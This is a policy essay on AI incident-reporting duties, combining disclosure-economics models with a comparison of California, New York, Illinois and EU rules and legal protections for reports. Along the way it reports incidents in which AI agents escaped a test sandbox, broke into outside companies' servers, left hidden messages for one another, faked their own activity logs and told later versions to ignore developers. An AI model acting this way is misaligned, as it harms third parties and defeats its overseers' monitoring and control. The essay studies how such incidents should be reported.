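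Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI developer knows about an incident. In the weeks before Anthropic discovered the false police tip, it would have looked to them like a company that knew and was keeping quiet. Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model where disclosure costs little and outsiders are unsure whether there is anything to disclose. For AI developers, disclosure is costly and outsiders are unsure, but Dye's model is more useful for isolating the effect of rivals' silence because it leaves out lawsuits and every other cost of disclosure.

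### A worked example

In this example, 1,000 developers again have safety quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half have evidence of their quality, such as monitoring records and an account of any incidents, and can publish it at no cost. The other 500, whose average quality is 0.5, have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. The public knows all this but not which developers are in which half.

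Let *t* be the value that people put on a silent developer. A developer with evidence will publish it if its quality is above *t* and hide it if its quality is below. The silent group then contains 500 developers with no evidence, whose average is 0.5, and 500*t* developers that are hiding, whose average is *t*/2. If people judge the group correctly, *t* is its average quality:

*t* = (500 × 0.5 + 500*t* × *t*/2) / (500 + 500*t*)

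This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.414. About 293 developers disclose and 207 hide. People cannot tell the hiders from the 500 developers that have nothing to disclose, so they value both groups at 0.414. This overvalues the hiders, whose average quality is 0.207, and undervalues the other 500, whose average quality is 0.5.

The result depends heavily on how many developers the public believes to have evidence. Smith shows that the threshold always lies below the average and falls as more firms become informed. In this example:

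| Share of developers with evidence | Value of a silent developer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 |
| 50% | 0.414 |
| 90% | 0.240 |
| 99% | 0.091 |

If everyone knew that almost all developers monitored their agents closely, silence would look very bad and few developers would risk it. If people think that most developers barely monitor theirs, a silent developer seems almost as good as an average one.

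Now suppose the law requires every developer with evidence to publish it, and all of them obey. The 207 hiders fall from 0.414 to their true values, so a developer at 0.4 loses very little while one at 0.1 loses most of what it had. The 500 without evidence rise to 0.5, because nobody can suspect them of hiding something anymore. In total, the hiders lose about 43 units of value, and the developers without evidence gain the same amount.

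The 293 developers that were already disclosing gain nothing. A developer with evidence of 0.45 disclosed before the law because people valued silent developers at 0.414, and they still value it at 0.45 afterwards. It may lose some business, because it used to rank slightly above a silent rival with no evidence and now ranks below one. That also gives developers a reason not to gather evidence.

A duty does help a developer that discloses against its own interest. Suppose a developer at 0.3 publishes because its staff insist. People value it at 0.3, but they value an identical rival that says nothing at 0.414. In the model, this gap of 0.114 is the penalty for being singled out, and the duty removes it by bringing the rival down to 0.3. If customers choose between the two companies, the candid one can then win back some of the business it had lost, though nobody thinks better of its safety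 than before.

### If people trust silence too much

So far, the example has assumed that the public interprets silence well. Suppose instead that people treat a silent developer as average, at 0.5, without asking why it is silent. Every developer with evidence below 0.5 then hides it, which raises the number hiding evidence from 207 to 250. A developer at 0.45 would lose 0.05 by disclosing, so even a company only slightly below average is now penalized for honesty.

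| Developer | Sceptical public, no duty | Trusting public, no duty | Public duty that all obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of 0.70 | 0.70 (discloses) | 0.70 (discloses) | 0.70 |
| Evidence of 0.45 | 0.45 (discloses) | 0.50 (hides) | 0.45 |
| Evidence of 0.20 | 0.414 (hides) | 0.50 (hides) | 0.20 |
| No evidence | 0.414 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the public is trusting, the duty lowers the valuations of the 250 hiders from 0.5 to an average of 0.25 and leaves the rest unchanged. A company at 0.45 that wants to be honest then no longer has to compete with equally flawed rivals that look better than it does. The level-playing-field argument is therefore strongest where customers are trusting.

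This can happen even if the public is only partly naive. If half the audience reads silence correctly, the other half assumes a silent developer is average, and a silent developer's value is the average of the two opinions, that value is about 0.457. The developer at 0.45 would then do slightly better by staying silent.

Experiments suggest that many people are too trusting when information is withheld. In a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders had private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then had to act. Both sides also reported their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless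 they received repeated feedback.

For example, if the information is a number from 1 to 5 and senders keep quiet only about 1s and 2s, a receiver who hears nothing should guess about 1.5. A receiver who makes this mistake might guess 3, the average of all five numbers, which rewards senders for hiding low numbers. Senders who expect that guess will start to hide 3s too if they gain anything by it.

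The unravelling argument depends on receivers being suspicious of silence and on senders knowing it. Jin and colleagues found that the senders in their experiment understood the receivers well, but the receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Customers of AI companies have a harder task than these receivers did, because a silent developer may really have nothing to disclose. They also get little feedback, since they learn that they misread a company's silence only when a hidden incident comes out, as when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google about the companies that Gemini had hacked. But the stakes in a laboratory game are low. A bank or an insurer that deals with several developers has more reason to be suspicious than a player in an experiment, and it can ask questions before signing a contract. The naive case probably describes ordinary users better than large customers.

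### Do AI incidents fit on one scale?

The worked example gives every developer a single score, but AI incidents differ in kind as well as in severity. One developer's agent might break out of a test environment, while another's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a few patients. A software company that runs agents on its own servers would worry more about the breakout, and a hospital would worry more about the advice. If people cannot agree on which is worse, it is unclear what assuming the worst about a silent company would mean. Milgrom proves that a single number can stand in for many kinds of information if people can rank any two pieces of it by how favourable they are, but AI incidents may not meet that condition.

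The best reply comes from Grossman, whose model treats quality as a list of characteristics and ranks the possible lists by how much a buyer would pay for each. The model needs only a buyer with preferences, not a natural scale of safety. The argument then works separately for each kind of buyer. The hospital can be suspicious of a developer that is silent about medical advice, and the software company can be suspicious of one that is silent about breakouts.

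The reply is incomplete because Grossman assumes identical buyers and admits that the results are hard to extend to many types of buyer. A developer publishes one report for everybody. If the report would reassure the hospital but alarm the software company or prompt a subpoena, the developer may say nothing, and the hospital will learn little from that silence. The reply is still good enough to show which way a duty shifts each audience's opinion, but it does not make 0.414 an estimate of anything in the AI industry.

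Limited attention causes a related problem. In a version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. OpenAI's framework came with reports on six incidents, while California alleges more than 80 losses of control. Milgrom's buyer would assume that the unpublished cases were at least as bad as the worst of the six, while a more trusting reader would take the six as typical.

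I think there is a more serious difficulty, which is that unravelling needs somebody with good news to go first.

A developer with no incidents cannot prove that it has had none, unlike a seller who can label a full box of apples. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 developers know of a serious incident and would be valued at 0.2 if people knew their records, while the other 700 have clean records and would be valued at 0.6. If all stay silent, people value each at the average, 0.48. A developer with an incident would lose value by revealing it, and the clean ones have nothing to show, so unravelling never starts.

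In this market, without a reporting duty, a developer that reveals its incident falls to 0.2 and trails every silent rival by 0.28. If everyone obeys a reporting duty, silence indicates a clean record, so the 700 clean developers rise to 0.6 and the other developers with incidents fall to 0.2. The candid developer is then level with the others that had incidents, but its gap with the clean developers grows from 0.28 to 0.4. Clean developers gain the most from the duty because it lets them show that they have nothing to report.

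Companies disclose more than these models predict. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often. Managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit for withholding bad news. Anthropic's October disclosures are hard to explain without such a motive, since neither the police nor the State Department had noticed anything.

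### Public and confidential duties

A duty to report publicly removes the penalty of being singled out for disclosing an incident only if the law covers that incident, companies obey the law, and customers know enough about it to understand what a company's silence means.

Partial compliance with a reporting law can leave honest companies worse off than having no law. If a fifth of the developers with evidence in the worked example still hid it whenever hiding it benefited them, a silent developer would be worth about 0.477, up from 0.414 without any law, because people would have better reason to trust silence.

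If reports are confidential, as they will be in New York, customers learn nothing new about any particular company. They still cannot tell a developer that is hiding something from one with nothing to disclose, so a sceptical public continues to value both at 0.414. Customers still single out a company that also publishes its report, but officials no longer do, because they now read other companies' reports too.

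Confidentiality also protects a company by letting it report without telling its customers. A developer at 0.2 can inform the authority and keep its public value of 0.414. Developers therefore lose less by reporting, but other companies' secrecy still harms those without evidence.

An authority could publish totals without naming companies. A sceptical public that had already guessed the totals would learn nothing, but a trusting public would learn that silent developers are worse than average. The receivers in the experiment similarly needed repeated feedback to become suspicious. If the trusting public then lowered its valuation of silence from 0.5 to 0.414, the developer at 0.45 would again do better by disclosing. The 500 developers with no evidence would also fall to 0.414, because customers would not know which companies the totals described.

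## What AI reporting rules require and which incidents they miss

A reporting duty puts rivals on an equal footing only for the incidents it covers, so the level-playing-field argument depends on how lawmakers define an incident. From January 2027, the largest developers will face four sets of rules. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a reportable incident, and the European Union has another.

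| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
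| Trigger | "Critical safety incident", usually involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Same | Same | "Serious incident" affecting health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
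| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new state technology office | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Published? | No, but anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | No, but anonymised annual summaries from 2028 | No, but anonymised annual summaries from 2029 | No |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

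The EU and California rules differ most in their fines. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites the article of the AI Act that lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, while California could fine the same company at most $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers had considered a maximum of $10 million. They lowered it and also narrowed the bill towards incidents that cause actual harm. A $1 million fine would give a developer little reason to report an incident if it expected to lose a major customer by doing so.

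### What the states require

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. In SB 53, whose definitions the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, it is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
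- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

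SB 53 allows very short reports. Its reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) justifies the duty on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page by saying that not all developers' voluntary reporting is consistent and sufficient. The law standardises reports but requires little detail, so two companies could describe very different failures in equally vague paragraphs and both comply.

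The states count their reporting deadlines from different events. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. If a developer had good evidence on a Monday that its model injured someone but took two weeks to confirm it, it would have to report to Illinois by Thursday. In California, it could argue during those two weeks that it had not yet discovered an incident.

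Illinois also sends every report directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company. New York's office only has to consider forwarding reports to its attorney general, and California's may do so. A developer worried about official retaliation would therefore find the same report riskier in Illinois.

All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine a developer for not reporting only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The law firm O'Melveny describes the California penalty this way, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and the Illinois act have the same limit. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little would break the law by not reporting, but it could not be fined under that law. Its larger rivals might reasonably doubt that it was following the same reporting rules.

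Even within California's law, "critical safety incident" has two definitions. The law's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, also counts a theft of model weights that only damages property, and it covers smaller models as well as frontier ones. An employee and a company lawyer relying on different definitions could therefore disagree about whether a theft qualifies.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

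OpenAI's agents escaped its control and broke into another company's servers. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the intrusion could have qualified as a critical safety incident only under the deception category.

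*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the intrusion against each element of that last category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July no public information showed whether they had tried to hide it. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties. It did show, however, that a model can attack a company without being told to.

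The case for deception became stronger after Snow spoke. According to Mission Local's summary, METR and Redwood Research's later analysis found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying the records that a developer relies on for monitoring is deception in any ordinary sense. A developer's 15 days to report begin when it discovers the incident, so this kind of evidence could in principle create a duty to report an event that officials had already placed below the threshold, although the dispute over catastrophic risk would remain.

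KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the incident fell outside the law because the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, so a company cannot avoid the duty to report just by calling an activity a test.

Senator Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* page reproduces the bill's definition, which covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. A model could increase that risk by acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". A company could still have disputed whether its incident demonstrably increased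 the risk, but nobody would have had to prove deception or wait for an injury.

Arnold and Llerena identify a circularity in the law that Newsom signed. A developer owes officials a report only if a model deceived it and the risk has grown, but officials often need a detailed report to judge whether either is true. The developer judges first, and it has a commercial reason to decide that the conditions are not met.

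### Why OpenAI notified the European Union

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a serious incident also concentrates on actual harm, but it has no minimum of 50 people or $1 billion. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), adds detail that the Act lacks. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so. It sets a separate deadline for each kind of incident:

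- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A break-in at another company fits the cybersecurity category well, which probably explains why OpenAI reported an event to the EU that it did not have to report to California. The Code's deadlines can also apply before a developer is certain of the cause. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, a signatory must report a disruption of critical infrastructure even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused it.

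Signing the Code is optional, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. A developer that has not signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay, a standard that leaves more room for argument than a five-day limit. In November 2025 the Commission published a standard template based on the Code's requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The EU has therefore gone further than the states towards a common form, although developers still disagree about when to fill it in.

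OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki as a message board, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. Hennis states that the company filed a report and that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published ten days later, states that OpenAI did not report the incident. Euractiv had asked the Commission directly about OpenAI's reporting, so its account is probably more reliable.

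Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed nothing about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. If OpenAI is right, it had no serious incident to report. On the researchers' account, the incident was a near miss or an attack, depending on whether the attempt did any damage. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

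The EU AI Act may not apply to some incidents in a developer's own test environment. It regulates models that companies put on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased prototype as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unsettled whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

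A separate part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps employers choose whom to hire. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the deadlines for reporting incidents under this part as 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and 2 days for widespread infringements. Because these rules depend on how a system is used, while the duties for general-purpose models depend on the model itself, a hospital's diagnostic tool could fall under the high-risk rules even if the company that trained the underlying model had no duty to report.

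### Incidents that remain voluntary

Most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 fall outside the state definition. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the German wiki or the cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's models got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip also injured nobody. The OpenAI model that wrote instructions for later versions of itself to ignore developers' messages injured nobody either, though that case comes closer to the deception category. California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, and if officials keep applying the threshold as Snow did, it will leave out the best-known incidents of the year.

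Reporting near misses is voluntary everywhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, though its own working definition includes near misses. The AI Act never mentions them. Hennis points out that the Code does, but mainly as something a developer should consider when identifying risks, reassessing its safety framework or updating its report on a model. If a developer found that a test environment meant to be sealed had been open to the internet for a week, the Code might require it to reconsider its safety measures but not to tell anyone why.

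The state laws also cover training and internal use. The official form includes a question about internal use, and large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months. A developer whose agent killed someone during an internal test would have to report the death. But most failures inside a company injure nobody, so the laws don't require developers to report them as incidents. The summaries might mention some of these failures, though the developer decides what goes into them.

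Reporting duties also depend on the model's size. If a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, California and Illinois only encourage its developer to report a critical safety incident, even a fatal one. Anthropic's false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The laws also bind developers rather than the companies that deploy agents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with SB 1047, which would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors too.

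Developers have a private channel for some of this information. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. Telling rivals about a near miss could help them avoid repeating it, but it doesn't give customers and officials a way to compare the companies.

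### The federal position

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes several older laws that apply to particular cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to report it under these laws if the behaviour leads to no data breach, loss to investors or harm to consumers.

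The investor rule binds Alphabet and Meta, but it did not bind their rival Anthropic when it disclosed its incidents in October, because Anthropic's shares were not yet trading. The difference may be small in practice, because Alphabet is so large that an intrusion costing it a few million dollars might not matter to its investors, even if it worried everyone else.

In October, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure. This went much further than these laws, but the task force stated no penalty and did not specify which incidents count. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

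Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions) and other problems. That list is much broader than the state definition and might include near misses. Without a definition and a penalty, however, each company will decide for itself what to report, and a cautious company will probably report more than a careless one. President Trump has called the accord that AI chief executives signed in September "morally binding", but that does little to clarify whether a company must report a failed escape attempt.

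A federal system could eventually replace the state reports. All three state laws allow a developer to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state designates it as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would also require the federal standard to include independent audits. Michael's system might qualify if the administration published it as guidance with terms as strict as the states' own, but not if it were only an informal arrangement between the White House and a few companies.

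Members of Congress have proposed several firmer rules:

- The FRONTIER Act comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, and RadarFirst, a compliance software company, lists serious-incident reporting among its aims. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill's reporting duty would begin on the day a developer crossed a computing threshold, whatever its revenue. An earlier draft had used revenue alone, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell would have owed nothing.
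- Another bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella quote its sponsor, who called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Its trigger is the behaviour itself, so a developer could not wait to see whether anyone got hurt.
- A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking precautions against harm, under a "duty of care" standard. This would check how a company prevents incidents and would not by itself make the company report them.

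Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current session ends on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a national law to become possible in the first part of 2027, when the new Congress arrives.

### How uneven triggers affect candid companies

A threshold creates a new group of companies that can lose by being candid, namely those with incidents just below it. Consider again the invented market in which 300 of 1,000 developers know of a serious incident and would be worth 0.2 if people knew it, while the other 700 have clean records and are worth 0.6. With no reporting duty, people value every silent developer at 0.48. Now suppose that a public duty covers only 30 of the 300 incidents. Those 30 developers fall to 0.2, and the average value of the 970 silent ones rises slightly:

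(270 × 0.2 + 700 × 0.6) / 970 ≈ 0.489

The narrow reporting duty has slightly increased the penalty for voluntary disclosure. A developer that volunteers an incident below the threshold now trails rivals that stay silent by 0.289, up from 0.28 before the law.

A much wider duty that covered 270 of the 300 incidents would keep those 270 developers from being singled out, since identical rivals would have to report too. But almost all the silent companies would then be clean, so people would value a silent company at about 0.584. Any of the other 30 developers that disclosed an incident would trail the silent companies by 0.384. This example treats incidents below the reporting threshold as equally bad as those above it. If they were milder, as they usually would be, the companies that disclosed them would lose less.

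State reports are confidential, so they would not change customers' views of developers. The uneven triggers matter more for how officials treat developers. Arnold and Llerena predict that, while most reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic partly fit this prediction. It asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Both had published accounts of their incidents, and the AI Office could not have made the same finding about a developer that had published nothing.

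Still, OpenAI could hardly have avoided questions about an intrusion that its victim had announced first. Not reporting an incident can also attract attention, as it did in the EU. When independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report, and coverage focused on the missing report. An authority can make hiding a known incident embarrassing by disclosing whether a company has filed a report, without publishing its contents. This works only after somebody else has discovered the incident.

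### Proposals to widen the duty

By August, OpenAI was asking California to extend SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposed trigger was conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise "the third party's confidential information". That would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but probably not the wiki posts, the police tip or agents that sabotage monitoring inside their own developer's network. OpenAI had already borne much of the penalty for disclosing an intrusion, so it stood to gain from a rule that made its rivals disclose theirs.

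Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting duty on what officials could learn from an event. Developers would report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they did no harm. An agency would need the power to adjust the list, because an event that is surprising this year may be routine next year. New York's office already has some of that power, since it may consider additional reporting requirements, including information from after a critical safety incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*).

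The rules proposed in GovAI's September policy brief would cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and follow-up to ensure companies fix what failed. Tracing matters particularly for preventing companies that report from being singled out. If an agent breaks into a server and nobody can tell whose it is, the company responsible can ignore its duty to report with little fear of discovery.

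The best argument against widening the duty is that it could produce too many reports. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. Agents constantly try unexpected things, so a loose definition of "near miss" could include every blocked attempt to open a forbidden web page. If 20 developers each filed 500 such reports a year, an agency with a small staff would receive 10,000, and the few that mattered would be hard to find. California's emergency office gave a similar reason for the present threshold, telling Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI developer.

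It is also reasonable to exempt tests designed to produce bad behaviour. A developer that asks its staff to trick a model into deceiving them should not have to notify the state whenever they succeed. The exemption becomes a problem only if it also covers behaviour the test was not designed to produce, such as a model gaining access to a third party's server during a hacking exercise.

These objections are a stronger argument for sorting the reports than for keeping the present threshold. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and treats triage of that information as one of the main design choices in implementing SB 53. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a small number of severe incidents need an urgent response, while developers could report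 many others periodically. If a detailed report would delay repairs, a simple notice could come first. They would also allow companies to combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems.

Under such a system, a developer might call the authorities within a day about an agent loose in a hospital's network, and list blocked escape attempts in a quarterly report. The quarterly reports would need a common definition of an attempt. Otherwise, the developer that counted most carefully would report the most attempts, and officials could wrongly conclude that its systems were the least safe.

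## Whether a report can be used against the company that files it

Confidential reporting keeps a developer's account of an incident from its customers, but a court can still use it as evidence. A law that requires every developer to report therefore makes each one create a document that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to see. Several legal protections can reduce this risk at different stages in the creation and use of a report.

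Suppose developer A's agent escapes from a security test, gets into a clinic's network and deletes part of a medication schedule. A patient receives the wrong dose and spends a week in hospital. Because A lost control of a frontier model and somebody was injured, A must report the incident to California. An engineer's first draft of the report includes the sentence "We saw the same alert in March and let the test continue."

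### One report, from first draft to trial

A would probably have such a draft even without a reporting law. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation. Under the guidance, as Hoefer describes it, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, look for root causes and write after-action reports. It also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, so a developer that follows it will write many more accounts of failure than the state laws require.

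Ordinary American law gives draft incident reports limited protection. A company can keep its requests for legal advice confidential, and courts also shield documents it prepares because it expects a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on the bank's data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. An AI company could have the same trouble with a report that its engineers needed to fix a test.

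Company A then files its report with the regulator. A *ban on use in enforcement* would stop the regulator from building a case on the report, though it could still build one from other evidence. A *reduced penalty* would let the regulator find a violation but impose a smaller fine or none.

Next, a journalist asks the agency for the report, and an *exemption from public-records law* lets the agency refuse. The exemption gives A none of the other protections, because it only limits what the agency must release to the public. A still has its own copy, and the agency can still act on what it has read.

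The injured patient sues, and the patient's lawyer demands every document A holds about the incident. To withhold the report, A would need an evidentiary privilege. California's public-records law expressly preserves litigants' existing rights to demand documents. The state's evidence code lets an agency resist disclosing information it received in confidence, but that privilege belongs to the agency and doesn't cover A's own copy. A judge might order the lawyer to keep the report confidential, which would protect A's trade secrets but still let the lawyer use the report.

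At trial, the rule against hearsay won't keep the report out, because it does not cover a party's own statements when the other side offers them. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs if a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so the jury might not hear that A sealed its test environment in August, though it could still hear what A's engineers knew in March. Only *immunity from liability* would end the lawsuit regardless of what the report contained.

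| Protection | What it would stop | What A would still face |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | The journalist's request to the agency | Enforcement, document demands and use at trial |
| Ban on use in enforcement | A penalty based on the report | Penalties based on other evidence, and the patient's lawsuit |
| Reduced penalty | Some or all of a fine | A finding of violation, and the patient's lawsuit |
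| Evidentiary privilege | The lawyer's demand for the report and its use at trial | A lawsuit that relies on other evidence |
| Immunity from liability | The patient's lawsuit | Damage to its reputation, and possibly criminal charges |

### What the AI laws protect

SB 53 limits public access to a company's incident reports but does not bar their use against the company. Its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act. It also lets the attorney general or the emergency services office send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they do not have to consider whether the recipient might sue the developer.

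In practice, A's main protection in California is that the report can be short. A's lawyers can leave the March alert out of it. If A learns more after filing, it may amend the report but does not have to.

New York has the same kind of exemption, and RAISE adds no privilege or immunity for the company. In Illinois, the report goes straight to the attorney general, so a ban on using it in enforcement would matter more there.

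The EU AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Commission and member states may still share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so a report that a company files in the EU could eventually reach US authorities. The Act allows for reduced penalties. When setting a fine, national authorities must consider whether the company reported its own violation, and the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the Code of Practice. But the Act sets no fixed reduction, and these provisions don't bind a court hearing an injured person's claim.

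### CIRCIA's stronger protections

Congress gave companies much more protection in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law requires operators in sectors such as energy and banking to report serious cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and it shields their reports in several ways:

- The reports are exempt from federal and state public-records laws.
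- Federal, state and local governments may not regulate or penalise a company using information they obtained solely from its report. The exception is a regulator that accepts these reports as satisfying its own reporting rules.
- Nobody can demand the report in a lawsuit or use it in evidence. The same applies to documents that the company created solely to prepare the report.
- Nobody can sue the company for having submitted the report.

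If A had similar protection, the patient's lawyer could not obtain the filed report or drafts written only for it. The lawyer could still obtain the March alert and any emails about it. The engineer's draft would also be obtainable if A had used it to repair the test, because it would then have had a second purpose. A cautious company might keep a separate set of documents written only for the government, though this would add work during an emergency.

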